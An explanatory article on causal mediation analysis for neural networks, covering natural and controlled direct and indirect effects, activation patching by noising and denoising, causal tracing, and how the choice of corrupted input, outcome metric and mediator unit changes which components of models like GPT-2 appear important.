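# Causal mediation analysis of neural networks: how sparse sets of mediators are found and whether they are stable

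## What are a mediator, a direct effect and an indirect effect?

Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of a cause on an outcome into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that reaches the outcome by other routes. Epidemiologists, psychologists and statisticians developed it to study how a treatment works once a trial has shown that it does. Since about 2020, researchers have also applied it to neural networks. In this setting, the cause is a change in the input, such as changing one word of a sentence, the outcome is a change in the network's prediction, and the candidate mediators are internal parts such as single neurons. Much of this research aims to find small sets of mediators that carry most of an effect. Some of it tests whether those sets stay the same when the inputs, the settings of the analysis or the trained network change. Both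 kinds of work require a precise definition of "an effect through a mediator", which researchers took from medical statistics.

### Five effects

The usual illustration is a drug with a side effect. It comes from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001), and *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) reuses it in applying the method to language models. The drug acts on a disease but also gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which affects the disease too, either by itself or by strengthening or weakening the drug. A trial that compares treated with untreated patients measures the combined effect of both routes.

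X is the drug (0 without it, 1 with it), M is aspirin intake and Y is the health outcome. M(x) is the amount of aspirin a patient would take with the drug set to x, and Y(x, m) is the outcome with the drug at x and aspirin at m. Y(x, M(x′)) is then the outcome with the drug at x and aspirin at the amount the patient would take under x′. If x and x′ are equal, this is the patient's outcome under x. If they differ, the drug and the aspirin intake come from different conditions. For example, Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome of a patient who takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it.

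The *total effect* is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), the whole difference that the drug makes.

The *controlled direct effect* is Y(1, m) − Y(0, m), where the analyst picks the level m, such as two tablets a day for everybody. Each level has its own controlled direct effect. A doctor who plans to prescribe the aspirin along with the drug would want this number.

The *natural direct effect*, Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)), instead holds each patient's aspirin intake at its untreated level. Pearl motivates it with a manufacturer who wants to eliminate the drug's headache side effect and needs to know whether the drug will still work. People will go on taking different amounts of aspirin for other headaches, so no single dose represents the population. The two kinds of direct effect can differ. Suppose that a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and that the drug works only when taken with aspirin. The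 natural direct effect for this patient is zero, because the untreated aspirin level is zero, but the controlled direct effect at a non-zero dose is not.

The *natural indirect effect* is Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). We withhold the drug but give the patient the aspirin they would have taken with the drug, so any change must come from the aspirin. It has no controlled counterpart, because fixing the aspirin blocks the route through aspirin, and the direct route has no variable we could fix to block it. This is why Pearl had written, a year before the 2001 paper, that the notion of an indirect effect lacked operational meaning.

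The *total indirect effect*, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), makes the same switch of the mediator in a patient who does take the drug.

James Robins and Sander Greenland had already defined a direct and an indirect effect of this kind in 1992. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), a retrospective on Robins's work, they called the direct effect "pure" and paired it with the total indirect effect. Pearl kept their definition of the direct effect but renamed it "natural". Pearl's natural indirect effect is also called the pure indirect effect, but *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart, 2020) uses "natural indirect effect" for both the pure and the total version and distinguishes them by an index. So a reader who sees only "indirect effect" has to check whether the paper switches the mediator with the cause absent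 or with the cause present.

### A worked example

Suppose the cause X goes from 0 to 1, the mediator is M = X, and the outcome is Y = X + 2M + 3XM. The cause alone adds 1 to the outcome, the mediator alone adds 2, and the two together add a further 3. So Y(0, 0) = 0, Y(1, 0) = 1, Y(0, 1) = 2 and Y(1, 1) = 6. Since M(0) = 0 and M(1) = 1, each effect is the difference between two of these values.

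| Effect | Contrast | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| Controlled direct effect at M = 0 | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Controlled direct effect at M = 1 | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Natural direct effect | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Natural indirect effect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | 6 − 1 = 5 |

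The natural direct effect and the total indirect effect sum to the total effect, 1 + 5 = 6. This is always true because the first adds Y(1, M(0)) and the second subtracts it, so the term cancels. The natural direct and natural indirect effects sum to only 1 + 2 = 3.

The missing 3 is the interaction, the term 3XM. It contributes only when cause and mediator are both at 1. The natural direct effect leaves the mediator at 0 and the natural indirect effect leaves the cause at 0, so neither picks it up. The total indirect effect switches the mediator while the cause is already at 1, and absorbs it. VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, treats this remainder as a component in its own right, the mediated interactive effect, which gives 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. In the notation above its general formula, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* spells out,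 is

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0, M(0)),

and here that comes to 6 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 3.

One can also split the total effect in the opposite order. Switching the mediator first gives a natural indirect effect of 2, and then switching the cause, with the mediator already at M(1), gives a direct effect of 4. The sum is again 6, but the share of the effect that runs through the mediator is now 2/6 instead of 5/6. Nguyen and colleagues see this as a problem with the question rather than a defect of the definitions. In their view, anyone who asks how much of the effect went through the mediator is assuming that the two routes do not interact, and getting two answers makes that assumption visible. They recommend the order with the total indirect effect to researchers who want to know whether any mediation takes place, and both orders to those with no prior preference.

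In linear models, the direct and indirect effects do add up to the total effect. Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from X = 1 back to X = 0. In the example, the reverse indirect effect is 1 − 6 = −5, so the total effect is 1 − (−5) = 6. In a linear model, the reverse indirect effect has the same size as the forward one and the opposite sign, so subtracting it is the same as adding the forward one. Without the 3XM term, the total effect in the example falls to 3, and both indirect effects have size 2. The older practice in psychology was to estimate the indirect effect by multiplying the regression coefficient of X on M by that of M on Y. Nguyen and colleagues list the absence of an interaction between cause and mediator among the conditions under which this product matches a causal indirect effect.

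In an extreme case from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, repeated in *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates*, a drug activates a protein, and the two then attack the disease together. Neither works without the other. If X is the drug, M the protein and Y the outcome, then M = X and Y = XM. The natural direct and indirect effects are both 0, while the total effect and the total indirect effect are both 1. Ranking candidate mediators by natural indirect effect would therefore discard the protein, even though the drug does nothing without it.

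How large such interactions are in a neural network is an empirical matter. When Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, the total effect came out close to the sum of the natural direct and natural indirect effects. They called this surprising, since the network is far from linear. It means that the counterpart of the 3XM term was small for that behaviour and those mediators, and it gives no assurance about others. (Interaction among several mediators is a separate matter, with its own section.)

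### Identification in people and in networks

Statisticians say that data identify an effect if the data and stated assumptions together determine its value. Natural effects in people are hard to identify, as a toy example from Nguyen and colleagues shows. A student named Bo may or may not join a college preparation programme, the mediator is self-awareness, and the outcome is readiness for college on a scale from 0 to 10. Bo would score 4 without the programme and 9 with it. If Bo joined but self-awareness stayed at its level without the programme, Bo would score 7. The natural direct effect for Bo is therefore 3 (7 minus 4), and the total indirect effect is 2 (9 minus 7). A researcher can't calculate either effect from Bo's data, because Bo either joins or does not, and only one of the three scores is observed.

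A randomised trial solves half of the problem. It cannot reveal the total effect for Bo, but it gives the average total effect, because chance makes the two groups comparable. It does not do the same for the mediator, which nobody randomised. *Sampling weighting strategies in causal mediation analysis* lists what natural effects usually require beyond the total effect's needs and including them:

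- no unobserved common cause of the treatment and the mediator;
- no unobserved common cause of the treatment and the outcome;
- no unobserved common cause of the mediator and the outcome;
- no common cause of the mediator and the outcome, observed or not, that the treatment itself affects.

Random assignment ensures the first two of these conditions, but the rest must be justified by argument. The last is easy to violate. In *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*, Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2022) imagine a programme for patients with bipolar disorder and a chronic illness. The mediator is good use of medical services and the outcome is quality of life. The programme also teaches patients to manage their symptoms, and better symptom management probably improves both the use of services and the quality of life. Because the programme affects symptom management, the data do not in general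 identify the natural effects, even if symptom management is measured.

Two more technical requirements are consistency and positivity. Consistency means that a treated person's observed outcome is the same as their potential outcome under treatment. This fails if, for example, one person's vaccination protects another. Positivity means that every kind of person has some chance of receiving each treatment and of having each relevant level of the mediator.

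The deepest difficulty concerns Y(1, M(0)) itself. It combines a treated person's outcome with the mediator value of the same person untreated, two facts from incompatible worlds. To estimate its average, Pearl's approach assumes that Y(1, m) and M(0) are statistically independent, if need be after adjustment for background variables. In the simplest case, without confounding, the natural direct effect is then

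Σₘ [E(Y | X = 1, M = m) − E(Y | X = 0, M = m)] · P(M = m | X = 0).

This formula averages the controlled direct effects, weighting each by how often its mediator level occurs among the untreated. Every quantity in it is observable, but it relies on an independence assumption. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* points out that no randomised experiment could test this assumption even in principle, because no experiment shows Y(1, m) and M(0) for the same person. Robins and Thomas Richardson objected that the formula therefore violates the principle that causal claims should reduce to possible experiments. Some statisticians instead use "interventional" effects, which give each person a random draw from the mediator values of comparable people rather than the person's own value under the other treatment. These effects need not sum to the total effect.

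Most of this difficulty disappears with a neural network, because one can run it again on altered text. The original text is called the clean input, and the altered text is called the corrupted input. Vig and colleagues used the prompt "The nurse said that", and replaced "nurse" with "man". Their outcome was the probability of "he" as the next word divided by the probability of "she". On the clean input the probabilities were about 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. On the corrupted input they were about 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. Vig and colleagues expressed effects as proportional changes, so the total effect for this pair was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

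The hybrid outcomes, which could not be observed for Bo, can be measured in a network with two more runs. Y(0, M(1)) is the output when the network runs on the nurse sentence with one neuron overwritten by its value from the man sentence. Y(1, M(0)) is the output when the network runs on the man sentence with that neuron overwritten by its value from the nurse sentence. This replacement is called activation patching, and the next section covers it. The four runs together give every effect in the table above except the controlled ones, which require setting the neuron to a chosen value.

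Confounding goes away for a related reason. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods in interpretability, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) treat a network's computation graph as its complete causal graph, with every internal part as a node between input and output, so there are no unmeasured variables outside it. Many parts inside the graph resemble symptom management in the bipolar example, because they respond to the input and then influence both the mediator and the output. These parts don't bias the result. In the run that overwrites the mediator, they take the values that the actual input gives them, and the output is computed without any assumption about independence.

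For a fixed pair of inputs, the effects are exact. A general claim about nurses and pronouns, or about gender in English, concerns a population of inputs, which rerunning the network does not supply. Vig and colleagues averaged over 2,873 sentences, made from 17 sentence patterns and 169 professions. Whether that average holds for other sentences depends on how these were chosen. In the same paper, the average total effect for the smallest standard GPT-2 model was 112.28 on the profession sentences, but 0.25 and 0.10 on two sets of longer sentences about who a pronoun refers to. Vig and colleagues caution that the sets differ too much in nature for a direct comparison of sizes, but such differences are also why an average from one set may not describe another.

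An average can also hide opposite effects. In the college example, the mean total effect over eight students is a gain of 1.625 points, but two of them lose a point. The choice of corrupted input also determines which cause is being measured. "Man" differs from "nurse" in gender, but it also doesn't name an occupation, so part of the measured effect may have nothing to do with gender. Separating the two requires a better pair of sentences, not more runs with the same pair.

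### Transformers and three test tasks

Nearly all the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current large language models. A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 small, the model used in many of the experiments).

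The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Each block computes a new vector from the current one and adds the two together. Researchers call the running sum at each token position the residual stream. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the initial vector and the outputs of all earlier blocks, and a later block can use information from any earlier one.

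An attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel, which are the parts that move information from one token position to another. For each position, a head computes weights that sum to 1 over that position and the earlier ones, then adds the weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream. The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, passes each through a nonlinear function, and condenses the result to the original length. The numbers in the longer list are the MLP neurons, though Mueller and colleagues also call any single coordinate of a layer's or block's output a neuron. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 heads in all, and 36,864 MLP neurons. Because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and the MLP is nonlinear, terms like the 3XM of the worked example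 can arise almost anywhere.

The model computes the logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, from the residual stream at the last position. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she" is the logarithm of the ratio that Vig and colleagues used. Many later studies use this kind of logit difference as their outcome Y.

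Three small tasks recur as test cases, chiefly because each has a clear right answer and an easy way to make a corrupted input.

*Indirect object identification*, or IOI, uses prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. A common outcome measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Changing only the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer.

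*Subject-verb agreement* tests whether the model matches a verb to its subject when another noun comes between them. After "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should be "are", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. The corrupted prompt is "The key to the cabinet", and the outcome compares the plural and singular forms of the verb.

In the *Greater-than* task, the model must predict a plausible end date. A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two digits above 32 make sense as the next token. The outcome is the total probability of the years after 32 minus the total probability of the years up to and including 32. The corrupted prompt replaces 32 with 01, which makes almost every ending acceptable.

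## How are these effects measured inside a neural network?

Researchers measure direct and indirect effects in a network by activation patching. They run the network on one input and overwrite one unit with the value it took on another input. A unit is any part of the network that the analyst treats as one variable, such as a neuron or an attention head. The procedure leaves several choices open, and these can change which effect researchers measure or how the same units rank.

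### Activation patching step by step

A capable language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses this prompt, with "The Louvre is in" as the corrupted input, to explain how to find the units that process the landmark.

1. Run the network on the clean input and record the output.
2. Run it on the corrupted input, record the output and store the value of every unit.
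3. Run the clean input again, but overwrite one unit with its stored value from step 2. The network computes everything downstream of that unit from the new value.
4. Compare the output with that of step 1, for example by how far the logit of "Paris" has risen relative to that of "Rome".
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next unit.

Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so the patch transfers only the information that distinguishes the Louvre from the Colosseum. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead identify the units that encode the language.

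### The 2020 study of gender bias in GPT-2

A few groups had switched individual neurons on and off by 2018. Mueller and colleagues credit Vig and colleagues with popularizing such interventions in 2020 by scoring neurons and attention heads based on Pearl's effects.

Their outcome Y is the probability of the continuation that goes against the stereotype, divided by the probability of the stereotypical one. In the nurse example of the previous section, this ratio of "he" to "she" rose from 0.14 to 13.1, a total effect of about 92.6. With the clean input as 0 and the corrupted input as 1, the other effects are averages over sentences of

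natural direct effect: Y(1, M(0)) / Y(0, M(0)) − 1

natural indirect effect: Y(0, M(1)) / Y(0, M(0)) − 1.

These are the usual contrasts divided by the baseline. A neuron that raised the nurse ratio from 0.14 to 0.28 would have a natural indirect effect of 1. Vig and colleagues divided by the baseline because the ratio varied widely between sentences, but the division also gives sentences with a very small baseline a lot of weight. In GPT-2 small, the average total effect was 129.36 for professions stereotyped as female and 15.16 for those stereotyped as male. Vig and colleagues suggest that the female professions carry stronger stereotypes.

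The neuron experiments used the 2,873 profession sentences described earlier, such as "The nurse said that" and "The nurse cried because". They patched each neuron only at the position of the profession word.

To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used Winobias and Winogender, two collections of sentences that test whether a system relies on stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun refers to. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the nurse and "was screaming" fits the farmer. The corrupted prompt replaces "she" with "he". The mediator was the set of attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words, which determine where a head takes information from but not what it passes on. For the main results, Vig and colleagues dropped sentences with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one.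 For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of the 160 Winobias development sentences and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. The results for heads therefore describe sentences on which the model already showed the bias.

The effects were concentrated in a few units. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them, and the first six chosen were in layers 4 and 5. Most other heads added little, and many reduced the effect. Patching about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching every neuron, and 57% of that group were in the word embeddings or the first hidden layer. On the profession sentences, a GPT-2 small with random weights had a total effect of 0.12, compared with 112.28 for the trained model, and its effects were not concentrated in a few heads.

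Vig and colleagues also compared the sum of the separate indirect effects with the effect of patching all units together. For heads, the two differed by between 0.7% and 11.3%, depending on the model. For the neurons of GPT-2 small, the separate effects summed to 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3. The joint effect must equal the total effect, because patching every neuron of the word "nurse", including the embedding, turns the run into the "man" run. Vig and colleagues took the gap as a sign that neurons work in synergy, but the ratio scale alone could produce a gap of about this size (see the discussion of outcome measures below).

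The effects were also concentrated in a few heads in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict text word by word. Results were mixed for masked models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa), which fill in a blank using the words on both sides of it. These models have no single obvious way to score a continuation of several words, so Vig and colleagues tried six. In the large version of BERT, the effects were concentrated in a few heads under one scoring method and spread out under another. In the base version of RoBERTa, the total effect ranged from 0.399 to 0.812 across the scoring methods. Vig and colleagues suspect that the scoring, rather than the models' internal workings, explains the disagreement.

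All of these models date from 2018 and 2019, and the largest has about 1.6 billion parameters. Many later studies patch a head's output instead of its attention weights.

### Two directions of patching

Vig and colleagues put corrupted values into a clean run. Researchers can also put clean values into a corrupted run and measure how much of the original behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda call these methods noising and denoising, respectively.

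| | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Input of the patched run | clean | corrupted |
| Source of the unit's value | corrupted run | clean run |
| Change in the outcome | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(1, M(1)) |
| Effect measured | natural indirect effect | total indirect effect, sign reversed |
| With Y = X + 2M + 3XM | 2 − 0 = 2 | 1 − 6 = −5 |

The sign is reversed because the total indirect effect is the effect of switching the mediator, and denoising switches it back. The last row uses the worked example from the previous section, where the outcomes for the two inputs differ by 6 points. Noising moves the outcome by 2 points, and denoising moves it back by 5.

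Noising tests whether a unit is necessary to maintain the clean behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Suppose the behaviour needs two units, A and B. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Restoring only one doesn't bring the behaviour back while the other is still corrupted, so denoising finds neither. If either unit is enough on its own, denoising finds both, but noising finds neither because the other unit maintains the behaviour.

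Whether noising or denoising finds a mediator depends on which input shows the behaviour. In the example of the drug that works only through a protein it activates, the effect appears under the corrupted input, X = 1. In that case, noising finds nothing and denoising finds the protein, even though the two causes are needed together.

The order of units in the network also affects which ones are found. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising finds both the head and the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already includes the effect of the head's output, while restoring the head alone leaves the second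 word wrong. A unit that restores the behaviour may therefore be only the last of several units that produce it.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how much the two directions disagree. They treat the clean input as the treatment, so their labels differ from those used here. Their "natural indirect effect" is the noising effect, and their "pure indirect effect" is the denoising effect. They ranked all attention heads of GPT-2 small by each effect and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical. It was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, 0.603 for the gender-bias task of Vig and colleagues, and 0.513 for Greater-than. For indirect object identification (IOI), it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it contained three unrelated names. Agreement was even lower in larger models.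 The correlation was 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on IOI with unrelated names and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on Greater-than.

The gap between the two effects is the mediated interactive effect from the previous section. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit on its size that depends on how far the input change moves the unit, how far it moves everything that bypasses the unit, and how curved the rest of the computation is. Replacing every name causes much larger movements than changing one noun from singular to plural. This fits the closer agreement between the two effects that Vig and colleagues found on Winobias, where only a pronoun changes. They plotted the two indirect effects against each other for each head and sentence, and the fitted line had a slope of 1.04 and an R² of 0.78.

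The choice between denoising (restoring a head's clean activation in a corrupted run) and noising (corrupting it in a clean run) can determine whether an analyst notices the head at all. When the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, denoising head 9 of layer 9 in GPT-2 small raises the logit difference by 2.575, the largest gain of any head. Noising the same head lowers it by only 0.294, which ranks twelfth. By contrast, the heads that detect a repeated name rank among the top 26 under noising, but denoising most of them has almost no effect, because the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name and the heads that would use their signal have nothing to apply it to.

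According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, noising is now the usual choice. It is also the default in *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models, which are networks that score a chatbot's answers. However, several influential results, including those on factual recall below, came from denoising. Running both directions is worthwhile when resources allow, because a large difference between their results measures interaction.

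### Where the replacement value comes from

Mueller and colleagues define an indirect effect broadly, as the difference between a normal run and a run in which the analyst sets the unit to any alternative value. The natural effects are the special case in which the value comes from the corrupted input. Four other sources are common:

- the unit's value on another input drawn at random (resampling);
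- its average over a dataset (mean ablation);
- zero (zero ablation);
- a run in which random noise disturbs the input.

Patching with a paired input is precise, but it misses units that matter equally for both prompts. For example, if one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching will not find a unit that only encodes that the answer is a country. Zero and mean ablation remove everything a unit carries, so they find more of the units the task needs, but also many that are unrelated to the difference between the prompts. Zero ablation has the further drawback that zero is an arbitrary value for a unit. If a neuron's activation is normally far from zero, later layers receive a value they rarely or never received in training.

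The best-known use of noise is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, recalls facts such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They first ran the prompt normally, then ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its clean value. Because this is denoising, their "indirect effect" on the probability of the correct answer is a total indirect effect with its sign reversed.

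Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention block usually had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of one type of block across ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered at most 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall the fact when the model processes the end of the subject's name.

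In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the MLP experiment with 145 pairs of real prompts, replacing the subject with a comparable one with the same number of tokens, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Noise produced a clear peak near layer 16, but the peak was barely visible with swapped subjects. Across the window sizes they tried, peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects. They do not call the noise results illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping localized the effects more sharply than noise did.

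Zhang and Nanda tentatively suggest that noise disrupts the model's normal operation as well as removing information. On clean IOI prompts, the name mover heads, which copy a name to the output, place 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After a swap, they attend similarly to the new correct name, but with noise they divide their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, recovered the whole logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise.

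Meng and colleagues tested the robustness of causal tracing by changing the distribution of the noise and by disturbing an additional token. The overall pattern stayed the same, though noise of one standard deviation, instead of three, had too little total effect to trace. But all of these variants add noise, so these tests cannot rule out a problem caused by noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens instead, wherever a suitable pair exists.

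### Which tokens to change and where to patch

A prompt often contains several words that matter, and changing different ones reveals different units. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" in IOI prompts, patching missed most of the three name movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every version of the method found all three. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" traces where the model processes which of the two names is the answer, while putting new names in the first two places traces where it processes the names themselves. Zhang and Nanda advise trying several changes.

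The analyst also chooses which token positions to patch. Meng and colleagues patched one position at a time, so they could locate an effect at the end of the subject. Zhang and Nanda patched the heads in IOI at all positions together, which shows that a head matters but not at which position.

Patching several layers together raises a similar problem. Zhang and Nanda compared the joint effect of neighbouring MLP layers with the sum of their separate effects on factual prompts. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed effects. A peak from a ten-layer window, like the one in causal tracing, therefore measures the layers' joint effect and may overstate what any of them does alone.

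### The choice of outcome

The same patch can look important or negligible depending on the outcome measure. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference between two answers mostly avoids this problem because it is close to a linear function of the residual stream, to which each unit adds its output. A given contribution therefore changes the logit difference by about the same amount at any starting level. It is also unaffected by units that raise both logits equally, such as a head that favours names in general.

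In factual recall, the choice of corruption method and metric affects which tokens appear to matter most. Zhang and Nanda compared the summed MLP effects at the subject's last token with those at its middle tokens. When they swapped the subject for another, the last token's effect was 4.33 times the middle tokens' effect by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. When they added noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference.

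Measuring probability can also miss units that work against the right answer, because probability cannot fall below zero. GPT-2 small has two such heads for IOI. After the swap, the original answer has an average probability of only 0.03, so a head can lower it by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean, which here required a drop of 0.027. Measuring probability therefore missed head 10 of layer 11, which scored −0.022, but measuring the logit difference detected it. When the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names, the starting probability was 0.0005, and measuring probability detected neither head.

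In denoising, the logit difference can make damage to the model look like partial recovery. The corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the correct one, and a patch that merely damages the model shrinks that gap. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately. For exploration, they prefer continuous measures to accuracy, which changes only when a patch pushes the model across a threshold.

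The outcome in the gender-bias study is a probability ratio, which is the exponential of a logit difference, so contributions that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. The gap between 4.0 and 112.3 is therefore not, by itself, evidence that neurons interact in the logits. A joint effect of 112.3 means that the neurons together multiply the ratio by about 113. If each neuron added a small fixed amount to the logit difference, with no interaction, the amounts would sum to the natural logarithm of 113, about 4.7. A small addition d multiplies the ratio by roughly 1 + d, so the separate proportional effects would also sum to about 4.7, close to the measured 4.0. The comparison is rough because the measured figures are averages over many sentences.

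Vig and colleagues repeated their analysis with three other measures, which used either differences between the two normalised probabilities or distances between the distributions. The relative pattern across heads and layers stayed much the same, but the effects looked less sparse in absolute terms.

### Log-odds effects that add up exactly

Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, chose definitions under which the direct and indirect effects always sum to the total. Distributivity concerns whether a statement about a group holds for each member. "Mia and Lin laughed" implies that Mia laughed. "Mia and Lin pushed a rock" may mean that they pushed it together, so it need not imply that Mia pushed a rock by herself. The models had to judge whether the sentence about Mia follows. The outcome Y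 is the odds of "does not follow", that is, its probability divided by that of "follows", and the cause is a switch from a verb phrase like "laughed" to one like "pushed a rock". The effects are

total effect: log [Y(1, M(1)) / Y(0, M(0))]

direct effect: log [Y(1, M(0)) / Y(0, M(0))]

indirect effect: log [Y(1, M(1)) / Y(1, M(0))].

Adding the last two logarithms multiplies the fractions, so Y(1, M(0)) cancels and the total effect remains. Ban and colleagues take this property from a 2010 paper by Tyler VanderWeele and Stijn Vansteelandt, and it holds however nonlinear the network is. They note that their "natural indirect effect" is the total indirect effect, whereas Vig and colleagues used the pure one. The sum is exact because the natural direct effect is paired with the total indirect effect, not because of the logarithms. The same pair added up in the worked example, which had no logarithms,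 and a log-odds version of the pure indirect effect could still leave a remainder.

Taking the logarithm changes the share of the effect assigned to each route. Suppose that restoring one neuron in the "man" sentence halved the ratio of "he" to "she" from 13.1 to 6.55. On the proportional scale of Vig and colleagues, the total effect of 92.6 would split into a direct effect of 45.8 and a total indirect effect of 46.8, so the neuron would carry about half of it. On the log scale, the total is 4.54 and the neuron's part is log 2, or 0.69, which is 15%. Both splits add up exactly to the total, so a statement that a unit carries half of an effect means little unless the scale is given.

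Measuring effects in log-odds also revealed changes that accuracy would have missed. Ban and colleagues tested six versions of DeBERTa and RoBERTa, all of which answered "follows" for nearly every pair, whichever verb phrase it contained. Yet in five of them, switching the verb phrase raised the log-odds of "does not follow" by a statistically significant average of between 0.31 and 0.86. In one version of DeBERTa with a total effect of 0.86, a single neuron, patched at all token positions together, had an indirect effect of 0.67.

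## Which parts of a network can serve as mediators?

Any quantity that a network computes between its input and its output can be a mediator, so the analyst has to choose a type of unit before measuring anything. Mueller and colleagues organise their survey around this choice and judge units by four main criteria. A small number of units should account for the behaviour (sparsity), they should do little else (selectivity), the explanation should hold for many inputs (generality), and it should match the network's own computation (faithfulness). In their assessment, finer units tend to be sparser and more selective but harder to search. They may also be less faithful if the analyst has to train something to find them.

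An exhaustive search requires one patched run per unit for each pair of inputs, so the compute it needs grows with the number of units. Patching each token position separately requires more runs.

| Unit | Number in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Layer outputs | 12 |
| Attention and MLP blocks | 24 |
| Attention heads | 144 |
| Direct connections between heads | 9,504 |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 |
| Groups of MLP neurons | 2^36,864 − 1 |
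| Directions | infinitely many |

### Layers, blocks and heads

An analyst patches a layer by overwriting the residual stream that leaves it. If the patch covers every token position, the rest of the network receives what it would have received on the corrupted input, and so produces the corrupted output. Every layer then has an indirect effect equal to the total effect, so the comparison cannot distinguish between layers. Patching a single position at a time, as in causal tracing, is more informative. Even then, the result does not show how the layer encodes the information, or how to change it without disturbing everything else in the stream. Mueller and colleagues consider layers good enough for editing a model or narrowing a search, but usually too coarse for explaining behaviour.

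Patching the output of a single attention or MLP block tests only what that block adds, because the residual stream carries information around it. The same is true of an attention head, whose output in GPT-2 small is a vector of 64 numbers. Heads are few enough to test one by one, and patching them can show where information moves between tokens. But most heads have several functions, and a patch affects all of them at once.

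### Neurons, and why sparsity depends on the units

Patching a neuron overwrites a single number. The main difficulty is polysemanticity, meaning that one neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things, such as capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Many neurons can also encode something jointly. Patching the whole group would capture this, but there are far too many possible groups to try.

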